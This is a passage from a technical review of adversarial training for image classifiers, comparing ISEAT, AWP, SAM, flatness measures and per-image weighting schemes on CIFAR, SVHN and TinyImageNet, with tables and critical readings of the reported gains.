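| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
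| MART | 39.0 | 45.3 | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all models, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on test images under attack (the rank correlation was 0.87). Flatness also worsened when robust overfitting began, and early stopping selected flatter weights. Networks that other groups had trained with early stopping, mostly with wider architectures, followed the same pattern.

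Flat minima seem to prevent robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training, more reliably than they raise the best accuracy a network can reach. AWP leads plain adversarial training by 8.5 points in robust accuracy at the end of training, but by one point, or ten test images, with early stopping. Entropy-SGD has the flattest minimum in the table by the average-case measure, but the lowest accuracy with early stopping.

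Confidence also contributes to the correlation. Label smoothing nearly halves the average-case value, from 1.21 to 0.65, but adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. It makes wrong predictions less confident, which lowers the loss under attack without correcting many of them. Stutz and colleagues warn that reducing this loss has little effect on accuracy when it is above about 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess among ten classes. They therefore measured the correlation with the loss, and the relationship with accuracy is less direct.

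Stutz and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about which kind of flatness matters. Wu and colleagues found random weight perturbations far less effective in training than adversarial ones, and concluded that the worst case mattered most. In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, worst-case flatness had a correlation of only 0.54 with the loss under attack. For example, AutoAugment and AWP reach almost the same robust accuracy, but AWP's worst-case value is nearly four times as high.

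The results from Stutz and colleagues do not justify replacing ISEAT's harmful shift with a random one, because a harmful shift may be the best one to train against even if a random shift ranks finished networks better. AWP improved both measures, from 1.21 to 0.35 in the average case and from 6.48 to 2.68 in the worst case. Stutz and colleagues add that the worst-case measure depends more heavily on the choice of ξ, which makes it harder to compare across methods. They still conclude that a method needs at least some flatness, average-case or worst-case, to succeed.

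### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial inputs

All of those networks trained on attacked images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) isolates the effect of weight shifts by leaving the images alone. It minimises

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of E[ L(x, y; θ + v) ],

and, like AWP, it finds v with one step up the gradient. Its original purpose was to raise clean accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested whether it also makes a network harder to fool. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with AutoAttack, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 32/255. The results are averages of three runs, in per cent:

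| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam optimiser | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, SGD optimiser | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, r = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, r = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | 58.3 | 52.4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rise in robustness from 3.4% to 25.4%. The 3.4% comes from training with the Adam optimiser. Ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) already reached 11.4%, so the gain over the better baseline is 14 points. Clean accuracy did not fall. Larger logits alone do not explain the gain, because AutoAttack includes an attack that ignores the scale of the logits.

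The attack in this test is weak, with a Euclidean length of 32/255, about one-fourteenth that of the usual change of 8/255 to every pixel value. Even so, SAM is much less robust to it than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute when clean accuracy matters most, because full adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 14 to 20 points in this test. Adversarial training with a budget of 16/255 weakens the argument for SAM, since it more than doubles SAM's robust accuracy at r = 0.4 while lowering clean accuracy by 4.4 points. However, it requires a PGD attack on every batch, and SAM does not.

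On CIFAR-10, SAM with r = 0.4 raised accuracy under the same attack from 31.7% to 51.8%. The gain was only 2.4 points on a wider network, though r may have been different. One table in the paper gives 47.8% and another 57.8% for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 run, so individual entries may be unreliable.

Weight shifts added much less when the training images were already adversarial. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, AWP raised adversarial training from 79.5% to 80.1% with the pixel-value budget, and from 84.8% to 86.3% with the Euclidean one. Flattening the weight landscape thus gives some protection against small input changes, but adversarial training already provides most of it.

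### A toy model of SAM

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with a small classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability p, and no small perturbation can change its sign, so it is robust. The other n features follow normal distributions with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Together they are informative about y, but an attacker can shift each one towards the wrong label.

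A linear classifier weighs the features. Let W be the weight on the robust feature divided by the sum of the other weights. Ordinary training gives

W₀ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).

Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, which multiplies W₀ by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small radius r multiplies W₀ by about 1 + 2r²/3. Both methods therefore make the classifier rely more on the robust feature. Robust accuracy rises with W until W reaches its value under adversarial training.

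Adversarial training increases W₀ far more than SAM does. With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and n = 100, W₀ is 0.110. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles this to 0.220, while SAM with r = 0.1 increases it by about 0.67%. The SAM formula gives a doubling only when r is about 1.2, where the approximation for small r no longer holds.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis of W applies only to this simple model and does not carry over directly to networks with many layers. The toy model gives a reason for the direction of SAM's effect, but not for the effect's size on CIFAR. The model also outputs only the sign of a weighted sum, so its predictions have no confidence level, and confidence matters a great deal for flatness in real networks.

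### Flatness from data augmentation

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, reason in the opposite direction, from inputs to weights. They prove that any weight shift of length up to γ changes a model's output in the same way as some input shift of length up to

γ · max over x of (s_θ / s_x),

where s_θ is the largest singular value of J_θ and s_x is the smallest singular value of J_x. A model with low loss on that whole neighbourhood of every training image therefore also has low loss at all the shifted weights. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, could flatten the weight landscape in this way if the copies fill the neighbourhood.

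The required neighbourhood can be very large. If the output barely changes along one direction when the input changes, s_x is close to zero and the ratio has no useful bound. The flatness theorem also guarantees only that the sharpest zero-loss solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the sharpest one without it. Adversarial training meets neither of the main conditions, because PGD produces single points rather than filling a neighbourhood, and the loss on attacked images stays well above zero. That may be why the theorem does not contradict the finding, described earlier, that adversarial training sharpens the weight landscape in logistic regression.

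Yoo and Yoon's experiments are consistent with the requirement that altered copies lie close to the original. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produces many such copies, while two methods that use another network to restyle or distort the image produce almost none. Yoo and Yoon found that augmentations with nearby copies improved robustness more consistently. The published version (2026) states the theory for augmentations that preserve the label. A logit penalty has the same restriction, since it helps only where the true class stays constant around an image.

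### The local guarantee from relative flatness

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives the clearest account of what flatness can guarantee. It splits a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a vector of features, and a last layer w, which turns the features into logits.

The starting point is an identity from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*. For any matrix A,

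w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so a change in the features has the same effect on the logits as a change in the last layer's weights. This extends the argument about a single linear layer given earlier to the last layer of a deep network. Petzka and colleagues used it to connect flatness with performance on new data, under the assumption that labels are constant around each training example in feature space.

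Walter and colleagues measure relative sharpness, which is low when the loss is flat. For cross-entropy on one image it is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖φ‖².

The three factors are the size of the last layer's weights, the network's uncertainty and the size of the features. The first corrects for simple rescaling between φ and w, but according to a footnote in an earlier paper by the same group, this simplified measure still changes when individual neurons are rescaled.

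The proof of local robustness has three steps:

1. Let C be a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor and q the smallest length of the feature vector. An input change of length at most d then alters the features by a relative amount of at most Cd/q.
2. The identity turns this into a relative change of the same size in w.
3. A Taylor expansion of the loss in w has a slope term, which the proof takes to be zero at a minimum, a curvature term, which κ limits, and a remainder, which depends on third derivatives.

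With K classes, F features and images scaled to a length of at most one, the result is

loss rise ≤ (C²d²/2q²) · κ + (C⁶d³/24q³) · KF.

A flatter minimum shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. Even with κ = 0, the formula keeps the loss rise below a tolerance t only for input changes of length up to

d = (q/C²) · (24t/KF)^(1/3).

For ten classes, 512 features, q = 1, C = 10 and t = 0.1, this distance is 0.0008. On the same scale, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a length of about 0.031, forty times as much. Walter and colleagues use the bound to show how flatness and the smoothness of φ combine, not as a practical guarantee.

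The zero slope in the third step is a strong assumption. Training can bring the average slope over all images to zero, but the slope for a single image is zero only when the network is fully confident in the true class. Adversarially trained networks are often much less confident than that, so the bound applies least well to the networks that ISEAT produces.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

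Flatness gives no guarantee further away because the uncertainty factor approaches zero whenever one class has a probability near one, even if that class is wrong. The next table shows the cat photograph under the attack from the first table of logits and then under a stronger, invented attack. The slope is ‖p − e_y‖, the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits.

| Stage | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Cross-entropy | Uncertainty factor | Slope |
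|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.349 | 0.434 | 0.39 |
| Attack just succeeds | 1.2, 1.6, −1.0 | 0.957 | 0.522 | 0.84 |
| Attack continues | −5.0, 5.0, −1.0 | 10.0 | 0.005 | 1.41 |

Walter and colleagues observed this pattern in four network designs. During a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, relative sharpness first rose, peaked around the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley". Estimates for four earlier layers of one network showed the same rise and fall. They also used a simple threshold on relative sharpness to distinguish clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy, but did not test it against an attacker who knows about the threshold.

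"Flat" here means low curvature. As the table shows, the loss for the true class is close to its steepest in the logits when the network is confidently wrong. It has almost no curvature there because it rises almost linearly. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in these flat valleys, but this is true only of the loss for the class the network predicts.

The evidence is more mixed for adversarially trained networks. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained a wide network with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked it with budgets of 12/255 and 24/255. The attack reached a flat region later as the training budget increased, and with training budgets above 5/255 the attacked images stayed in sharp regions. ISEAT trains at 8/255, so flat regions where its networks make wrong predictions with high confidence are probably rarer within reach of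 the usual attack.

Walter and colleagues also changed flatness without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50, and followed the loss along a very weak attack. With large s, the loss stayed level around each image and then rose abruptly. Images with a wider level region tended to have lower relative sharpness on the original network, measured at the clean image. This supports the local half of their claim. They have no separate theorem for the global half, which rests on these experiments and on the way confidence removes curvature.

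Scaling also shows that a flat loss can make a network look more robust than it is. Multiplying w by s cannot change the predicted class of any image, clean or attacked. Yet when Walter and colleagues raised s from 1 to 100, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the network's clean accuracy. The adversarial examples they had found at s = 1 still fooled every scaled network. The flat loss had only left the attack without a usable gradient, the same kind of masking that Croce and Hein had traced to large logits.

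Flatness can rank a less robust network above a more robust one. Walter and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one, whose basins were about 20 times as wide. The adversarially trained network was nevertheless less flat as measured by the trace of its Hessian, which was about 1.0, against 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. This is consistent with the results of Stutz and colleagues, who found that flatter networks were more robust among adversarially trained networks.

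### How a logit penalty responds to confidence

Loss flatness and logit stability change in opposite directions when the logits are scaled. If enlarging the last layer multiplies all the logits of the cat photograph by 10, the uncertainty factor on the clean image falls from 0.434 to 0.00009. Relative sharpness falls to about a fiftieth of its former value, even though ‖w‖² grows a hundredfold. The squared distance between the clean and attacked logits rises from 1 to 100, and the attacked photograph is still classified as a "dog". This change would lower a curvature penalty and raise a logit penalty, although the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

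A logit penalty therefore stops training from flattening the loss merely by raising confidence, although training can still lower the penalty by shrinking the logits, as described earlier.

The penalty also remains active in regions where the model is confidently wrong. In the last row of the table above, the attacked logits are a squared distance of 65 from the clean ones. With λ = 0.1 and an image weight of 1, the penalty's gradient is −1.4 for "cat" and +0.8 for "dog", so training raises the first attacked logit and lowers the second. Cross-entropy pushes the same way, with gradients of about −1 and +1. Methods and measurements that rely on curvature alone miss such images, but AWP does not, since it trains on the height of the loss and never computes its curvature.

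Like flatness, however, the penalty is local. It does not directly limit what the network does just outside the training budget, where Walter and colleagues found that a flat loss can rise abruptly.

If the joint term shrinks the logits, predictions become less confident and the curvature of the loss can rise. A network trained with the term may then look sharper than one trained without it, even when its logits are more stable relative to the lead of the true class. A fairer comparison would rescale each network's logits to the same average lead on clean images, which doesn't change the predicted classes, and then measure how much the loss rises under weight shifts.

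## Should every training image be regularised equally?

The ISEAT loss weights each image's penalty separately, giving the strongest regularisation to the images that an attack harms most. Li and Spratling chose this rule after studying how adversarial training distributes robustness among training images.

### Adversarial vulnerability and the robust shortcut

The adversarial vulnerability (AV) of an image is the amount by which an attack raises its loss:

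AV = L(x+δ, y; θ) − L(x, y; θ).

Because cross-entropy is −log p_y, AV equals the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's clean probability to its probability under attack. The cat photograph's AV is 0.61. An AV of 1 means the attack divides the true class's probability by about 2.7, and a negative AV means the perturbation makes the image easier to classify. AV depends on the attack, since a weak attack gives every image a low value.

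For a small perturbation, AV is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the slope of the loss times the change in the pixel. If the attack shifts every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction, the total training loss is about

Σᵢ [L(xᵢ) + ε‖∇ₓL(xᵢ)‖₁].

Training can lower this total by flattening the loss around every image, or by making it steeper around some images and flattening it by more around others. Suppose two images each have an AV of 0.5. An update that changes the values to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the average to 0.45 but leaves one image more exposed than before. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut and argue that an imperfect attack makes it more likely. If the attack moves a pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss, training can reduce the loss on the attacked image by making that slope steeper.

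This argument shows only that the shortcut is possible, which is true whenever training minimises an average. To see whether it happens, Li and Spratling trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used 50-step PGD to track the AV of the training images. During training, the average AV of the most vulnerable tenth rose, while that of the least vulnerable tenth fell below zero. The standard deviation of AV across the training set also grew.

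### Disordered robustness

Li and Spratling then took the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and moved each training image progressively further in the direction PGD had chosen. About 20% of the images changed class within the budget ε, and about 5% did so within a third of it. Roughly half kept their class at twice the budget.

About 14% of the images kept their predicted class even at the largest possible shift, about 33 times the budget. A shift that large pushes most pixel values to one end of their range, so little of the photograph remains. In one example, the network's confidence in "truck" rose from 47% on the clean image to 74% on the unrecognisable one. Li and Spratling call this disordered robustness, because a sensible classifier should respond to a change that destroys the image.

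Some of these cases may reflect a failed attack. For the examples that Li and Spratling plotted, moving from the clean image in PGD's direction lowered the loss, while random directions raised it. PGD had therefore not found a harmful direction for those images, and a long move in a harmless direction is a poor test of robustness. However, the loss stayed very small in the random directions too, which suggests that the images resist small changes.

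Li and Spratling conclude that hard-to-attack images are already over-regularised. Their method, ISEAT, penalises these images least, but they acknowledge that it does not fix disordered robustness.

### Does uneven vulnerability cause robust overfitting?

Li and Spratling fine-tuned an adversarially trained network for ten epochs to test for a link with robust overfitting. They applied the input-only stability term, with strength η, to just the 10% of images in each batch with the highest AV. As they raised η from 0 to 4, the spread of AV on the training images fell and robust accuracy on the test images rose. Clean accuracy fell, which limited the gain in robust accuracy.

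They compared the result with three other networks. Robust self-training (RST) uses extra images that another classifier has labelled, and robust accuracy is against 50-step PGD:

| Training | Standard deviation of AV | Mean AV, most vulnerable 10% | Images with AV of at least 1 (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.467 | 1.527 | 12.38 | 51.78 |
| AWP | 0.351 | 1.120 | 5.52 | 54.68 |
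| RST | 0.443 | 1.378 | 9.96 | 57.68 |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable 10% | 0.196 | 0.633 | 0.14 | 55.95 |

The targeted penalty made vulnerability far more even than the other methods, and gave higher robust accuracy than AWP. Li and Spratling say this verifies a relation between uneven vulnerability and robust overfitting, but the result does not establish that one causes the other, because a logit penalty can improve robustness and reduce AV whether or not evenness matters. A better test would be to apply the same penalty to a random 10% of images, or to the least vulnerable 10%, and see whether robust accuracy rises as much. RST also shows that a network can be more robust without its vulnerability being much more even, although its extra data makes the comparison less direct.

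The spread of AV also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving all the logits of the cat photograph cuts its AV from 0.61 to 0.33, so a penalty that shrinks the logits can make AV look more even across images without protecting more of them.

Li and Spratling also varied the penalty strength λ in the full ISEAT method on WideResNet-34-10:

| Training | λ | Fall in robust accuracy, best to last checkpoint (points) | Standard deviation of AV |
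|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | 5.20 | 0.322 |
| ISEAT | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.293 |
| ISEAT | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.278 |
| ISEAT | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.285 |
| ISEAT | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.200 |

They read the table as support for their explanation, since overfitting and the spread of AV both tend to fall as λ rises. But the weakest penalty achieves 87% of the total reduction in overfitting with only 24% of the total reduction in the spread of AV. The weight shift probably explains most of that first drop in overfitting, because ISEAT shifts the weights at every value of λ and AWP alone removes most robust overfitting.

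Li and Spratling acknowledge in the preprint that robust overfitting does not require uneven vulnerability, since a very large network could fit every training image so well that AV was near zero on all of them and still overfit. Uneven vulnerability may contribute to robust overfitting, but these experiments do not show that it is the main cause.

### The rank weight

In ISEAT, AV includes the effect of the weight shift:

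AVᵢ = L(xᵢ+δᵢ, yᵢ; θ+v) − L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The method ranks the m images in a batch from most to least vulnerable, starting at r = 0, and gives each one the weight

w = 1 − r/m.

A batch of four might look like this:

| AV | Rank r | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 3 | 0.25 |

Li and Spratling use ranks so that the weights do not shrink when AV falls late in training, but ranks don't reflect how much the AVs differ. Four images with AVs of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 are almost equally vulnerable, yet they would receive the same four weights as four images whose AVs were far apart.

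To measure what the weighting adds, Li and Spratling fine-tuned the same adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 with different versions of the joint stability term. The figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

| Weighting | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (every image has weight 1) | 85.15 ± 0.70 | 56.20 ± 0.19 |
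| Only the most vulnerable 10% | 85.53 ± 0.03 | 56.36 ± 0.02 |
| Linear rank weight | 85.63 ± 0.13 | 56.46 ± 0.14 |

Li and Spratling write that weighting improves both accuracies "considerably". Fine-tuning with the unweighted penalty gained 2.78 points of robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, and the rank weight added 0.26 points, or about 26 of the 10,000 test images. The added gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, so with three runs per version it could still be due to chance.

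Even this small lead may come from a weaker penalty rather than from treating images differently. In a batch of 128, the average rank weight is about 0.5, so at the same λ the weighted penalty is roughly half as strong as the unweighted one. This alone could explain the higher clean accuracy. Li and Spratling list no separate λ for the unweighted version, and a fairer test would tune λ for each.

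The gain from rank weighting may also be small because it strengthens an emphasis that squared distance already places on images whose logits move further. If an attack moves one image's logits twice as far as another's, the first image contributes four times as much to an unweighted penalty.

### Other ways to weight vulnerable images

MART, described earlier, gives its divergence term more weight when the network has low confidence in the true class on the clean image. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, use the probability on the attacked image instead. Their method, ARoW, minimises a cross-entropy on the clean image plus

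2λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) · (1 − p_y(x+δ)).

They derived the last factor from an upper bound on robust error. They derived a second bound that leads to almost the opposite rule, CoW, which multiplies the divergence by p_y(x) and so gives more weight to images whose clean versions the network classifies confidently.

These rules can disagree about which image needs more help. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 on image A, and from 0.30 to 0.20 on image B. The AVs are 0.69 and 0.41. In a batch containing only these two images, the weights would be:

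| Method | Basis of the weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 1 − clean probability | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ARoW | 1 − attacked probability | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| CoW | Clean probability | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| ISEAT | Rank of AV | 1.00 | 0.50 |

MART and ARoW regularise image B more strongly, which is hard for the network to classify even before the attack. ISEAT puts more weight on image A, where the attack does more damage.

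Yang and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit from weighting than Li and Spratling did. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 55.01% accuracy under AutoAttack without label smoothing, compared with 54.31% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher. The gains were mostly on less robust images, as expected from the weighting rule. Among the test images that were least robust after plain adversarial training, ARoW classified 357 correctly under ten-step PGD, compared with 317 for TRADES. Among the most robust images, the counts were 3,529 and 3,524.

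CoW did almost as well as ARoW with nearly the opposite emphasis. Under AutoAttack's logit-ratio attack, ARoW reached 55.17%, CoW 54.79% and MART 51.87%. MART differs from CoW in its classification loss as well as its weights, so its lower score does not show that its weighting is wrong. The small gap between ARoW and CoW suggests that which images to favour matters less than having a penalty at all.

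### Weighting the classification loss

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which weights the cross-entropy itself. The argument is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on images near a decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates this closeness by counting the PGD steps, κ, that pass before the network misclassifies the image. With K steps in total, the version that Yang and colleagues tested uses

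ω = [1 + tanh(5(1 − 2κ/K))]/2,

which GAIRAT then rescales so that the weights average one. An image that the network misclassifies from the start receives about 22,000 times the weight of one that survives every step. In ISEAT, the largest ratio in a batch of 128 is 128, and it applies only to the penalty.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) shows that GAIRAT is less robust than it appears under ordinary PGD. Multiplying the logits by 10 while computing the attack reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against plain adversarial training, where robust accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%.

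Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Multiplying GAIRAT's logits strengthened PGD, whereas Croce and Hein had strengthened it by dividing very large logits. This suggests GAIRAT's logits are small, which leaves the softmax too flat to direct PGD towards the nearest rival class.

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own training runs. GAIRAT reached 67.27% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 46.41% against AutoAttack, while plain adversarial training reached 57.50% and 53.98%. In their preprint, Li and Spratling reject direct weighting of the loss because earlier work had found that it overfits the training attack and gives a false sense of security. ISEAT leaves every image's cross-entropy at full weight.

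### Is the method new, and is the opposite strategy defective?

Li and Spratling claim that adapting regularisation to each image's adversarial vulnerability is new, but ARoW already regularised less robust images more strongly in June 2022, nine months before the ISEAT preprint. Neither version of the ISEAT paper cites ARoW. Li and Spratling do discuss MART, GAIRAT and InfoAT, the last of which weights a logit stability penalty by an information measure for each clean image. ISEAT differs from these earlier methods in its measure of vulnerability and its rank formula.

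Li and Spratling also criticise the opposite strategy, which trains vulnerable images against weaker attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed one form of it, friendly adversarial training (FAT), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). FAT stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies an image, so an easily fooled image receives fewer attack steps than a resistant one. ISEAT reaches 56.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.48% for FAT. Li and Spratling say this result supports their view that the strategy is "fundamentally defective".

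The comparison cannot support such a broad claim, because ISEAT also has a weight shift and a logit penalty that FAT lacks, and the weighting rule added at most a fraction of a point in the ablation. FAT was also about six points less robust than plain adversarial training, which is better evidence against it. However, FAT was designed to preserve clean accuracy, and its clean accuracy was higher than ISEAT's (87.97% against 86.02%).

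Other results support perturbing difficult images less. Li and Spratling class Robust Weight Perturbation with this strategy because it leaves high-loss images out of the weight perturbation, and it is more robust than AWP in their own comparison. Yang and colleagues combined TRADES with FAT on an 18-layer network and reached 49.83% under AutoAttack, about the same as the 49.56% for TRADES with AWP. Shorter attacks on vulnerable images therefore need not severely reduce robustness when the loss also contains a divergence penalty.

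Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, go further and argue that fitting hard attacked images causes robust overfitting. They found that successful remedies avoid fitting these images, either by giving them smaller perturbation budgets or by replacing their labels with targets that are easier to fit. They criticise GAIRAT for doing the reverse.

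This may be compatible with ISEAT's rule, although the two seem to conflict. For vulnerable images, ISEAT puts extra weight on keeping the attacked logits close to the clean ones, not on fitting the labels. The clean logits may be an easier target than the label when the network is unsure about the clean image.

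## How much does it help, and how firm is the evidence?

Rank weighting adds little, so most of ISEAT's benefit must come from its other two parts, AWP's weight shift and the logit penalty. Li and Spratling compared the complete method with plain adversarial training on four image datasets, then tested its parts separately on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy below means accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, unless stated otherwise. Their own figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

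### Gains over plain adversarial training

| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, ISEAT | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, ISEAT | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.90 | 86.02 | 53.42 ± 0.59 | 56.54 ± 0.36 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 with IDBH | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.03 | 88.50 | 54.16 ± 0.70 | 59.32 ± 0.08 | 5.16 |
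| CIFAR-10 with extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 90.59 | 59.53 ± 0.40 | 61.55 ± 0.10 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 56.15 | 53.19 | 25.12 ± 0.22 | 28.17 ± 0.14 | 3.05 |
| SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | 90.55 | 91.08 | 47.48 ± 0.59 | 54.04 ± 0.68 | 6.56 |

On CIFAR-10, ISEAT correctly classifies about 312 more of the 10,000 test images under attack, and clean accuracy does not fall. The gain is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result on CIFAR-100 is less favourable, because the network correctly classifies about 305 more images under attack but 296 fewer clean images.

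The gain with IDBH, the data augmentation method, partly reflects longer training. ISEAT ran for 400 epochs and the baseline for 200, because plain adversarial training with IDBH got worse when it ran longer. Each method therefore had a schedule that suited it, but AWP with IDBH, also trained for 400 epochs, would have been a more informative baseline.

The gain over the baseline is smallest when training uses 500,000 extra images. With the same extra images, the gain over methods that perturb the weights is even smaller, at 1.50 points over AWP and 1.19 over Robust Weight Perturbation. Li and Spratling expect gains to vary with the amount of robust overfitting, which would explain a smaller gain when training images are plentiful.

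The ISEAT paper gives no result for AWP alone on CIFAR-100 or SVHN, so the gains there cannot be credited to the logit penalty. Wu and colleagues had already used AWP with the same 18-layer design to raise the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 3.49 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.76 points on SVHN. They tested against PGD-20, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so their figures are not directly comparable with ISEAT's gains of 3.05 and 6.56 points. But the figures are close enough that AWP might account for most of ISEAT's improvement.

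### TinyImageNet and the final checkpoint

The TinyImageNet experiments include stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from successive points in training. It is another way to find a flatter minimum, and it needs no weight attack. The table gives the results for PreAct ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint and at the last one:

| Training | Clean, best | Robust, best | Clean, last | Robust, last |
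|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.39 | 18.17 | 46.69 | 12.27 |
| Adversarial training with SWA | 49.47 | 19.96 | 47.78 | 12.97 |
| ISEAT | 48.26 | 20.55 | 48.71 | 20.17 |
| ISEAT with SWA | 47.58 | 20.90 | 49.18 | 20.68 |

At the last checkpoint, ISEAT leads plain adversarial training by 7.90 points, but early stopping reduces the lead to 2.38. Adding SWA to both methods reduces the lead at the best checkpoint to 0.94 points, and ISEAT's clean accuracy is then 1.89 points lower.

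The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. ISEAT leads plain adversarial training by 3.12 points at the best checkpoint, and the declines given earlier (5.20 points for plain adversarial training and 0.36 for ISEAT) imply a lead of about eight points at the end of training. ISEAT therefore does much more to prevent robust overfitting than to raise peak robustness. Adding SWA raised ISEAT's robust accuracy from 56.54% to 57.09% in one CIFAR-10 setting, but Li and Spratling saw no similar gain in the other.

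### Sensitivity to the strength of the penalty

The earlier table for different values of λ gave the amount of robust overfitting. The same CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 86.43 | 55.17 |
| 0.01 | 86.68 | 55.44 |
| 0.05 | 85.24 | 55.30 |
| 0.1 | 86.02 | 56.54 |

Raising the penalty weight λ tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, changes robust accuracy by only 0.13 points, but doubling it to 0.1 adds 1.24. This jump is odd for a penalty whose strength changes smoothly. Li and Spratling give no standard deviations for the sweep, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is noise. They also chose the largest value in the table, so it is unclear whether a stronger penalty would do better or worse.

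Even the weakest penalty improves on plain adversarial training by 1.75 points. Much of that gain probably comes from the weight shift, but the sweep has no run with the weight shift on and λ = 0, which would show directly what the penalty contributes over a full training schedule.

### What the joint term adds to AWP

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. Li and Spratling took a WideResNet-34-10 that had completed plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 40 more epochs with different parts of the method. The learning rate was 0.01 for the first 20 epochs and 0.001 for the last 20.

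| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.90 ± 0.57 | 53.42 ± 0.59 |
| With the weighted input-only term | 84.10 ± 0.27 | 54.50 ± 0.17 |
| With AWP | 86.04 ± 0.27 | 55.26 ± 0.15 |
| With AWP and the unweighted joint term | 85.15 ± 0.70 | 56.20 ± 0.19 |
| With AWP and the weighted joint term (ISEAT) | 85.63 ± 0.13 | 56.46 ± 0.14 |

AWP accounts for 1.84 points of ISEAT's 3.04-point gain, about 60%. The joint term adds the other 1.20 points with rank weighting, or 0.94 without it. Both gains over AWP are several times their standard errors, so the joint term improves on AWP alone on this network.

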